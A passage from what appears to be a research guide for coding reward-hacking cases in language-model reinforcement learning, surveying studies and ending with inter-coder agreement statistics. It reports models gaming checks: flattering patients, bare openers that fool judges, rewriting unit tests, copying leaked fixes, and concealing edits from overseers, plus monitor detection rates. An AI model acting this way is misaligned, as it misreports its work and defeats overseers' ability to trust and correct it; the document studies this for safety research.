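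They applied the grader to three sets of human preference data, the kind used to train reward models. In each set, they took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A reward model could therefore learn to favour agreement with such claims from Chatbot Arena and to disfavour it slightly from Community Alignment.

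Rubrics can also push a model towards wrongful agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges whose rubrics either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher with the rubrics that emphasised these values. The researchers had chosen 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. The experiment therefore shows that well-meant criteria can reward wrongful agreement, but gives little evidence of how often they do.

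Agreement in a finished model also does not prove that training rewarded it. Placing a matching user profile before the question, with no further training, raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda describe a case in which the reward is fully known. They trained Qwen3-4B to answer patients' questions without written reasoning. Each prompt ended with a leading question that suggested a diagnosis, which was correct half the time. A response earned 1 point if a judge found it consistent with a physician's answer. A wrong response earned 0.5 points if it agreed with the patient and 0 otherwise. The half point imitated a judge biased towards agreement.

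A policy that always agreed would score 1 point on half the prompts and 0.5 on the rest, an average of 0.75. The starting model answered these questions correctly in only about 25% of attempts, so agreeing scored much higher than trying to answer correctly. A policy that always gave the right diagnosis would score 1, so the researchers call agreement a suboptimal strategy.

The responses also became more sycophantic, although the reward had no term for tone. They used phrases such as "You're absolutely right" more often, validated the patient's worries before answering, and overstated how serious the problem was. Wong and colleagues list these changes without counting them. The phrases may have spread because GRPO reinforced them along with the agreement that earned the half point. They may also have made it easier for the judge to recognise agreement. To find out, researchers could delete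 the phrases and have the judge mark the responses again. If the marks stayed the same, the phrases would fail the attribution condition, but agreeing with a wrong diagnosis would still be a case of exploitation.

### Text that triggers a judge's error

A judge can also reward a response that doesn't answer the question. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked each of the policy's responses as correct or incorrect, given the question and a reference answer. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Most were openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no solution after them, and the judge kept marking them correct.

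The reward had no length term, and the judge's errors are enough to explain the collapse. If a policy solves half its problems and the judge accepts a bare opener 70% of the time, the opener receives a higher average reward than an honest attempt.

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such responses on five sets of questions. Four of the responses were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and the other six were openers in various languages. None contained an answer, so every acceptance was an error.

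| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest for one response on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The first five judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The researchers built the last judge as a fix by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on 160,000 ordinary judgements and 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers.

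A judge that performed well on ordinary answers could still be exploited. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders on a sample of 500 answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), but such a sample contains few answers that consist only of an opening phrase until a policy learns to write them.

The cause of the error seems to vary by task. Removing the question from the judge's prompt lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning questions. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the rate on some question sets and raised it on others.

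None of the seven actions in the codebook describes this behaviour exactly. *Omit* fits best, because the response leaves out the entire solution and a colon cannot please or instruct a judge. However, the wording sometimes affects whether the judge accepts the response. On AIME problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted a blank space 17.9% and "Solution" 90.9% of the time. Coders should record the exact text, in case the codebook later needs a separate answer for trigger text.

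### Measuring judge error with a panel

Most judge errors are less obvious than accepting a colon. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured them by giving a second set of graders the same responses and rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose marks were not used in training, graded the policy's responses to 300 test questions.

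The exploitation rate concerns only the criteria for which the policy has just begun to receive credit:

E = Σ wNJ / Σ wN.

The sums run over all criteria and test questions, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 only if all three panel members reject the criterion, which makes the measure conservative. Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the whole panel rejects the two with weights of 3 and 2. The rate is 5/10, or 50%. If one panel member accepts the criterion with a weight of 3, the rate drops to 20%.

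| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The 65% rate counts only new credit, so it does not mean that 65% of the policy's total reward was undeserved. The rate can also rise without any increase in false credit. If 39 of 100 units of new credit are false and the honest gains then shrink from 61 units to 21, the rate becomes 39/60, or 65%. Honest gains did stop in the medical run with the weak judge, where the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 350 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450. But the weak judge's score kept climbing, so false credit must have been accumulating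 as well.

Results were similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score. Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose similarly in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters and in the original seven-billion-parameter policy. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

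The panel also makes mistakes. The researchers compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 judgements per field, using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the "pass" and "fail" classes. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The weak training judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while the strong one scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel's members. The strong judge may therefore be right when it credits a criterion that the panel rejects, so the 15–28% figure under the strong judge is much less reliable evidence of exploitation than the rise under the weak one.

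Panels are also expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a measure that needs no second grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and compared the probabilities the policy assigned to those responses with and without the rubric. The difference shrank as the policy learned to meet the rubric unprompted. The measure followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. It can help engineers decide when to stop training, but it does not identify which criteria the policy exploits.

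Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence with newer Qwen models and a single stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On HealthBench-Hard, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. They argue that a constant bias in either judge could shift that judge's scores but could not make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. They concede that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy's style changes. The two studies support each other but are not fully independent, since both used GPT-4o-mini as a training judge and drew on the same collection of rubrics.

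### Three ways of misreading a criterion

Across their four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 instances in which the training judge gave new credit for a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. They sorted the errors into three classes:

- **Partial compound (36.0%):** the criterion has several parts and the judge accepts some of them. It might ask for a drug's dose and timing, for instance, and the response gives only the dose.
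- **Implicit as explicit (34.6%):** the judge credits a claim that the response never makes, or accepts a recommendation without the reason that the criterion requires.
- **Imprecise verification (29.4%):** the judge accepts a related concept or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

The grading prompt required judges to credit a criterion only if the response met every part of it, though the response did not have to cover every item in a list of examples. The first class therefore consists of judge errors, not gaps in the rubric.

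The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but each class made up nearly the same share of both judges' errors. These shares also barely changed between medicine and science or during training. The researchers suggest that the classes reflect basic limits of checking answers against rubrics, rather than the weaknesses of one model.

The method may also have made the proportions look alike. GPT-5.4, which was also a panel member, wrote a one-sentence description of every failure, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, assigned each description to a class. GPT-5.4 was instructed not to mention the subject matter and to begin every description by stating that the judge had failed. These instructions removed much of what might have distinguished medicine from science, and prevented GPT-5.4 from saying that the judge was right. Human coders could test this explanation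 by classifying a sample of the failures from the original criteria and responses, without seeing GPT-5.4's descriptions.

Even if the proportions hold up, the classes describe the judge's errors, not the policy's behaviour. In the five facets, they are subdivisions of *misjudgement*. If the policy had discovered a particular trick, the share of one class should have increased. The stable shares fit a simpler account, in which the policy writes more material that almost meets the criteria and the judge keeps making its usual mistakes. The shares could also have stayed stable if one trick became more common within a class while others in that class became less common.

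The 53,447 instances amount to far fewer cases in the taxonomy. If they all involve the same action, they count as four cases, one for each combination of domain and judge.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer. To separate this problem from judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model with the one trained under the strong judge, first using the medical rubrics and then without them. On 304 of the 432 questions where both comparisons produced a majority winner (70%), the panel preferred the trained model when it used the rubrics but the original model when it didn't.

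The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a seven-point scale, rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% concerned avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised satisfaction of the first kind of criterion from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

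Some of the panel's preference for the original model may come from its grading instructions. When grading without a rubric, the panel was instructed to look especially for false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Disagreement was less common with HealthBench's rubrics, at 33% of 718 questions. Those rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content, which fits the explanation, but the lower rate could also be because the policy had never trained on them. A better test would add criteria against false and irrelevant statements, keep the judge the same and train again.

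Overall quality in medicine still declined under the stronger judge, but about half as much as under the weak one. The two flaws can therefore occur in the same run, and coders should record them as separate cases.

Yang and colleagues tried removing a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so that no criterion counted every time. They did not change the judge or the wording of the rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe rubric exploitation as overfitting to one fixed set of criteria, and random removal follows the same logic. For the largest model, removing about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's late-training score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the removal.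 Because random removal disrupts any strategy that depends on particular criteria, coders cannot tell from its success whether the judge or the rubric was at fault.

### Planting a known bias

Researchers can test a category's cause directly by building the flaw into the judge. CHERRL, a 2026 method described by Yang and colleagues, injects known biases into a judge and detects when the policy exploits them. Because the experimenters know what the judge wrongly rewards, they do not have to infer it from the responses.

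The same approach could show whether coders are right to separate praise for the user from praise for the answer. Researchers could train three policies, one with a judge that adds half a mark for opening compliments, one with a judge that adds the same bonus for self-praise, and one with neither bonus. Coders would label the responses without knowing which run they came from. If the behaviours have separate causes, compliments should increase mainly in the first run and self-praise mainly in the second. If both increase in both runs, a single category for praise may be enough. Each condition needs several runs, because chance can determine which exploit a policy finds first.

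The half point in the medical experiment by Wong and colleagues is a planted bias of this kind. Their comparison runs removed the whole loophole, including the leading questions, so they do not isolate the effect of the half point. A cleaner comparison would remove only the half point.

A planted bias can show that a flaw is sufficient to produce a behaviour, but not that ordinary judges have the flaw. To test ordinary judges, researchers have to edit real responses, for example by deleting a compliment, and see whether the judge's score changes.

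### Two coded records

The two records below come from medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues that used the same starting model and rubrics. In both, the policy appears to gain credit by adding material, so the action is *inflate*, but the flaw differs.

| Field | False credit under the weak judge | Rubric gap under the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Mahmoud and colleagues, first-hand | Mahmoud and colleagues, first-hand |
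| Model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Reward design | GPT-4o-mini applies a weighted rubric | GPT-OSS-120B applies a weighted rubric |
| Training stage | Reinforcement learning, throughout the run | Reinforcement learning, final checkpoint |
| Behaviour | Responses contain material that partly or loosely matches the criteria | Responses contain more of the listed content, but are longer and less accurate |
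| Evidence | Unanimous rejection by three models; falling HealthBench score | Comparisons by three models with and without the rubric |
| Rate | Share of newly credited weight that the panel rejected: 39% at first, 65% later | Opposite preferences on 304 of 432 questions |
| Origin | Spontaneous | Spontaneous |
| Intended goal | Good medical answers; stated | Good medical answers; stated |
| Credit | Known | Known |
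| Shortfall | Known for the pattern; any single verdict may be wrong | Potential: no human ratings, and the instructions favoured short, accurate answers |
| Attribution | Potential: nobody removed the material and rescored the responses | Potential: the evidence is correlational |
| Target | Judge | Judge |
| Action | Inflate | Inflate |
| Flaw | Misjudgement | Gap |
| Visibility | Output | Output for the padding; outside evidence for the factual errors |

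## Coding exploits of checkers, tests and environments

A checker normally gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same output, so coders rarely need a second grader to establish that a program passed. Establishing how it passed is harder. The output may satisfy a weak check, the policy may submit a leaked answer as its own solution, or the policy may change the check itself. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) name the same three kinds of exploit when they define reward hacking in *OWE-Bench*, their benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks.

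| | Weak check | Leaked answer | Changed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A list of examples in place of a rule | A published bug fix, copied | A test rewritten to pass everything |
| Rerun with the original checker | Passes | Passes | Usually fails |
| Rerun with a stronger checker | Fails | Usually passes | Usually fails |
| Main evidence | The output | The log of actions | Files before and after |
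| Action | Fit or omit | Fetch | Alter |
| Flaw | Gap | Open access | Open access |
| First repair to try | Test the missing requirement | Put the answer out of reach | Grade with a copy the policy cannot edit |

The reruns matter most for leaked answers. A copied bug fix is usually a good fix, so better tests will not expose the copying. Copying is a problem only if the model was supposed to solve the problem itself.

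*AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses two categories, flawed rewards and environments with too few constraints, and describes the boundary between them as fuzzy. Using leaked answers and changing tests would mostly both fall into the second category, although hiding the answers doesn't stop a model from changing the tests.

### Outputs that satisfy a weak check

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a short rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". Since many differently worded rules can be right, the checker only tests whether the answer gives every train the correct label, so an answer that lists the eastbound trains by name also passes.

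To find such answers, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars without changing their colours or other properties, then checked the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails, so they counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second.

| Model | Solved after renaming, hardest 250 puzzles | Shortcuts, hardest 250 | Shortcuts, all 1,000 |
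|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

On the hardest puzzles, the original checker would have passed GPT-5 nano about 77% of the time instead of 3%. GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models failed most of these puzzles but took no shortcuts, so difficulty alone does not cause shortcut-taking.

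Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained by reinforcement learning with checkers. Their comparison between models is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo models trained this way took no shortcuts. The two 32B Olmo models make a better comparison because they had the same kind of training, but Olmo-3.1 was trained for longer. It produced 13 shortcuts, while Olmo-3 produced none.

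The training experiment provides stronger evidence. It compared two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model, each trained for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the check on renamed puzzles. In the first run, the rewards under the two checks rose together until about step 250, then separated, ending roughly 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In the second run, the difference stayed near zero. Only the checker differed between the runs, so the loophole in the original checker is the likely cause.

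### Leaked answers

Programming tasks often use bugs that someone has already fixed in a real project. The agent gets an old version of the project, but the fix may still be available in the project's stored history, in a newer release or on the internet.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes agents retrieving such fixes during training. Engineers removed the links to later versions, but late in reinforcement learning the agents found new routes to the published code. The engineers then blocked commands that combined a link to a code repository with a network tool. When they read transcripts afterwards, they found the behaviour had effectively stopped.

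Cursor trained its model Composer 2.5 on tasks that required rebuilding features deleted from a project. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a run in which the model recovered the outline of a deleted function from a leftover cache. An outline is only part of a solution, so coders should mark attribution as potential unless someone reruns the task without the cache.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a more thorough defence. The developers cut off network access, cleaned the environments and had a dedicated agent search for remaining leaks until it found none. During training, a grader also set the reward to zero for any rollout with a confirmed leak. In this design, a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean. If one of four rollouts solves the problem, one copies the fix and two fail, the honest and copied solutions each get +0.5 without the correction. With it, they get +0.75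 and −0.25 respectively. The copied solution then fails the credit condition, and coders should classify it as a near miss.

Confirmed leaks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout the final run. At about 25,000 rollouts per step, that could still mean up to about 500 confirmed leaks per step, plus any the grader missed.

The record form's example, an audit of SWE-bench Pro, found retrieval in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes, or about 55% of all its attempts, but did not show how many of those successes depended on it. Cursor also ran the benchmark with the project history sealed and internet access restricted, and the model's score fell by 14 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model could therefore probably have solved about three quarters of the problems in that 55% without retrieval. This estimate is rough because the restrictions may have missed some leaks and may also have blocked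 documentation that honest attempts use.

The number of attempted exploits is a poor guide to how many earn credit. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, counted attempts, successful retrievals, and successful retrievals that ended in a pass. On one benchmark with network access, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had rates of 90.1%, 79.2% and 72.1%, respectively. On another without network access, GLM-5.3-Flash made attempts in 56.6% of runs and never succeeded. *Incident-Arena* (2026) similarly separates attempts from exploits, and exploits from those that earned the reward. In the record form, credit counts as known only for the last group.

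The same model can look honest or dishonest depending on the set-up. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested nine models on 20 difficult tasks in an environment with no fix to find. Eight of them searched for one, some through the project's raw storage and then across the whole disk. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8. Its only flagged action was looking at installed packages in a task about a broken build, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have this problem, but Cursor's audit found frequent retrieval by a version of the same model. The two results may not conflict, because Gui's agents had no network access and could not edit files, and Gui counted routine browsing of the project's history as honest.

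Researchers also disagree about whether a model is exploiting a task when it reproduces a published fix it saw in training. Gui treats this as honest work, while Ludwig and colleagues count it as an exploit once the model acts on what it remembers. The codebook's *fetch* requires a source that the task forbids, and Ludwig and colleagues' standard prompt didn't forbid any. When they added an instruction to work independently, attempts on the first benchmark fell from 58.7–91.0% to 9.4–14.2%. Coders should therefore count recall as *fetch* only if the task forbade it and the transcript contains evidence of it, and as a near miss otherwise.

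### Changes to the check

Cole and colleagues cite developers' reports of models learning to special-case or bypass unit tests during reinforcement learning, including a 2025 report by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) follows a similar process step by step in two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. The models trained on programming problems and earned 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for passing every test. The researchers deliberately let the models rewrite the test function but never suggested doing so.

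From the first training step, many rollouts rewrote the tests, but most of these attempts failed because the model's own solution could not pass the new tests. From about step 10, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that any solution would pass, and this soon dominated training. The pattern recurred with five random seeds for each model.

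A coder who counts attempts at tampering would report that it began immediately, declined and then returned, while one who counts only credited rollouts would report that it rose at about step 25. Coders should therefore record whether they counted attempts or credited rollouts.

Whether models resumed tampering depended on how often honest solutions earned reward. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never resumed tampering, although Llama did. Lowering the limit on how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update brought tampering back sooner. This is expected from how GRPO calculates advantages. Ignoring the half point for compiling, a successful rewrite in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.87 if no other rollout succeeds, but only +0.88 if eight others solve the problem honestly.

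Tampering with a check does not raise a model's score when the grader uses its own copy. Cole and colleagues reviewed 2,912 runs by 14 models and found exploit attempts of any kind in 38 (1.3%). Some agents changed evaluation files, but this never raised a score because a separate program graded the work with untouched code.

A run can fall outside the definition even if the model successfully changes the tests. *EvilGenie* describes a run in which Gemini altered the test script before its last trial, and labels it reward hacking. Gemini's solution was also correct under the original script, so the run would fail the inclusion test, which requires a shortfall.

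### Exploits that researchers asked for

The largest collection of exploits in this area, *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), comes from agents that were told to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended. The agents attempted 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. More than 40,000 trials yielded 395 candidate tasks, and further trials and checks confirmed 331 as exploitable. The dataset contains 3,632 exploit trajectories from three models.

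At least 18% of the tasks had a weakness that one of the agents could find when told to search, and the true share may be higher because a failed search does not prove a task secure. These counts don't measure how often a model would exploit the same tasks unprompted. They are also an imperfect measure of the models' ability to find exploits, because the models followed the instruction to search to different degrees. In the second round of trials, Claude Opus 4.6 still solved the task honestly 42% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 2% of the time.

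Bercovich and colleagues sorted the trajectories into 11 overlapping categories and assigned 6,447 labels, about 1.8 per trajectory. The most common category is *hollow implementation*, which covers 2,243 trajectories whose solutions pass the tests but contain no real logic. The label doesn't specify how a solution passed. An agent could write a hollow program that satisfies a weak test, or write one and replace the system tool that the test relies on.

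The published labels therefore give only a range for each of the three kinds. Three of the labels mostly describe changes to the check or to something it depends on: replaced system programs (428 trajectories), altered shared data (322) and manipulated timers, counters or scores (236). Between 428 (12%) and 986 (27%) trajectories changed the check, depending on how much these labels overlap. Leaked answers are even harder to count, because one label covers both reading an answer key, which is *fetch*, and reading the checker's code to learn what it tests, which usually leads to *fit*.

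### Exploits and poor engineering

Bad code can pass tests without exploiting them. METR (2026) asked the maintainers of three software projects to review patches from five models, and found that the maintainers would not merge many of the patches that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. A maintainer may reject a patch for its style or for touching too many files, neither of which necessarily helped it pass.

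The training of MiMo-V2.6 produced cases that are harder to classify. Without a grader for code quality, policies under pressure to pass more tests increasingly suppressed errors, relaxed validation and added code for situations that might never arise. Each of these changes can be a clumsy precaution or the reason a test passed.

Coders can use the attribution condition to distinguish an exploit from poor engineering by replacing the suspicious part of the solution with a plain version and rerunning the tests. If the solution still passes, the part is poor engineering. If it fails, coders still have to decide whether the original solution falls short of the goal. Suppressing an error that would have failed a test is an exploit if users would encounter the same error. Extra code for an old version of a library is legitimate if the task asked for support for that version.

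Partial solutions are the largest grey area. *EvilGenie* has a separate class for heuristic solutions, which work on many inputs without solving the problem in general. For instance, a program might try all possibilities on small inputs and give a fixed answer on large ones. Of Claude Code's 145 attempts at problems with clear instructions, 3 were classed as hardcoding test cases and 30 as heuristic solutions. Counting the heuristic solutions as exploits raises its exploitation rate from 2% to 23%.

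The credit condition removes most of the disagreement. Of the 30 heuristic solutions, 24 failed the visible tests and so earned nothing under pass-or-fail scoring. Three passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and three passed both, so only these six need a closer look. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) leaves out heuristic solutions that show no sign of having been built around the tests, which suggests a way to judge the six. A fixed answer that matches only the inputs in the test file is *fit*, but one that happens to be right for most large inputs could be an honest last resort.

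### Concealment as a facet

Some taxonomies treat concealment as a kind of exploit. Bercovich and colleagues gave 38 trajectories a label for presenting an exploit as legitimate behaviour. But a test suite gives no credit for a misleading explanation, so each of these agents must also have passed in some other way. If coders had to choose one category, they would lose either the method or the concealment. It is better to record concealment as a sixth facet, with four answers:

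- *None found.*
- *Disguise:* the output imitates honest work in a way that hides the exploit.
- *False report:* the model describes its work untruthfully.
- *Removed traces:* the model deletes or alters evidence of what it did.

Concealment requires an action that makes discovery harder, so it is a separate facet from visibility. A copied bug fix may be visible only in the log even if the agent did nothing to hide it. In one of Cole and colleagues' runs, by contrast, a model called Inkling edited the program that collected its changes so that it would hide edits outside the permitted files. The model later undid this.

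It is often unclear whether a model is disguising an exploit. GPT-5 sometimes answered the train puzzles with a list of individual cars written in the form of a rule. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded concealment as well as the shortcut. But the prompt asked for a rule, so a model might write its list as one just to follow the required format. The plain list passed the same checker, so writing it as a rule earned no extra credit there. Coders should mark disguise in such cases as potential.

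Coders should also base this facet on actions where they can, because models differ widely in how much of their reasoning they show. Bercovich and colleagues ran a monitor on their exploit trajectories, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. The monitor caught 82% of the exploits when it could read the agents' commentary and 44% when it saw only their actions and the results. A model that writes little will appear more honest than it is if coders look for concealment only in what it writes.

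### Two coded records

The audit of SWE-bench Pro already supplies a record of leaked answers, so these two cover a weak check and a changed one.

| Field | Labels without a rule | Rewritten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Helff and colleagues, first-hand | Wu and Tang, first-hand |
| Model | Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO | Phi-4-mini-instruct |
| Reward design | Checker tests whether the answer labels each train correctly; maximum reward 10 | Checker gives 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing all tests; the policy can rewrite the tests |
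| Training stage | Reinforcement learning, from about step 250 of 500 | Reinforcement learning, from about step 25 |
| Behaviour | Answers pass with the original names and fail after renaming | Policy replaces the tests with code that always passes |
| Evidence | Rewards under both checks; comparison run with the stricter checker | Labelled rollouts at every step; five random seeds; comparison run without access to the tests |
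| Rate | Share of rollouts not given; final gap of about 3.5 points | Most rollouts late in training; given only as a curve |
| Origin | Spontaneous | Spontaneous, although the researchers granted access on purpose |
| Intended goal | A general rule; stated | A correct program; stated |
| Credit | Known | Known |
| Shortfall | Known | Known for the pattern; a single program might still be correct |
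| Attribution | Known: changing only the names removes the credit | Known for the pattern: without access to the tests, the policy earned much less |
| Target | Checker | Checker |
| Action | Fit | Alter |
| Flaw | Gap | Open access |
| Visibility | Output | Output |
| Concealment | None found in this run | None found |

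## Checking that coders agree

Coding depends on judgement. When a response consists only of the word "Solution", one coder might record the action as *omit* and another as *appeal*. If trained coders often differ like this, the number of cases in each category depends on who did the coding, and so does any ranking or prediction based on those numbers. Researchers can measure how often coders disagree by having several people code the same cases separately.

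### The procedure

1. Train the coders on practice cases that will not appear in later rounds.
2. Have at least two coders code a sample independently. They should see the same evidence, but not each other's answers or any labels from the source.
3. Calculate agreement for each facet before anyone discusses the cases.
4. Discuss the disagreements and work out what caused each one.
5. Revise the codebook where its wording was the cause.
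6. Repeat the independent coding with fresh cases.

Suppose an agent raises a time limit, and one coder records *alter* while the other finds no case. If the second coder overlooked the user's request for fast code, the codebook doesn't need to change. If the user never mentioned speed and the coders inferred different goals, the codebook needs a rule for inferring goals.

The last round needs new cases because coders remember what they decided in the discussion. They should also come from other training runs, since rollouts from one run tend to look alike. Researchers should publish the agreement measured in this round before coders discuss the cases.

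The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) is a precedent. It groups 14 ways that language-model agents fail when working together into three categories. Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces, or records of runs, and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, which is high. MAST's developers also built a language-model judge to apply the taxonomy on a larger scale.

Fifteen traces are few for 14 failure modes. A mode that occurs in 5% of traces has a 46% chance of appearing in none of the 15, so the agreement figure mostly reflects the common modes. MAST also counts any run that misses the task's objectives as a failure. Coders of reward exploitation have to judge credit and attribution as well as whether the run fell short, so they may find it harder to agree.

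### Agreement beyond chance

Two coders who answered at random would still agree on some cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, give the formula as

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed share of cases on which the coders agree. P_e is the share we would expect if each coder gave the same number of yes and no answers but distributed them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for anything worse.

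Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 reports is a case of reward exploitation. The table shows one sample where exploitation is common and one where it is rare.

| | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 2 |
| Both say no | 45 | 92 |
| Only the first says yes | 10 | 3 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 3 |
| Observed agreement | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.905 |
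| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.37 |

In the first sample, one coder says yes to 50 reports and the other to 45. By chance, they would both say yes to 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5% of reports and both say no to 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5%, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. In the second sample, each coder says yes to five reports, so chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905 and kappa is 0.035/0.095, or about 0.37.

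The second pair of coders agrees more often but has a much lower kappa. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that it begins when one answer covers more than about 60% of cases. The paper also found that another coefficient, AC1, was less sensitive to this imbalance. In the example with rare exploitation, AC1 is 0.93. Publishing that figure alone would be misleading, because of the eight reports that at least one coder marked yes, both coders marked only two yes. Since a taxonomy depends on the positive cases, researchers should publish the four counts along with any coefficient.

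Kappa is also unstable when one answer is rare. If the second pair had both said yes to two of the six reports they disagreed on (one that only the first coder had marked yes and one that only the second had), their kappa would have risen from 0.37 to 0.65. The same change would have raised the first pair's kappa only from 0.70 to 0.74. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, recommend showing this uncertainty with a bootstrap interval. A program draws 100 reports at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the coefficient. It does this a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

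Researchers can get more positive cases by adding suspected exploits to the sample. Kappa then measures agreement in that sample rather than in the whole collection, so they need to report how they chose the sample.

Researchers commonly call values above 0.6 "substantial", but Zapf and colleagues advise caution with fixed cut-offs because the coefficient depends on how common each answer is. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) also warns against comparing scores across different metrics and tasks.

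### More coders, missing codes and several labels

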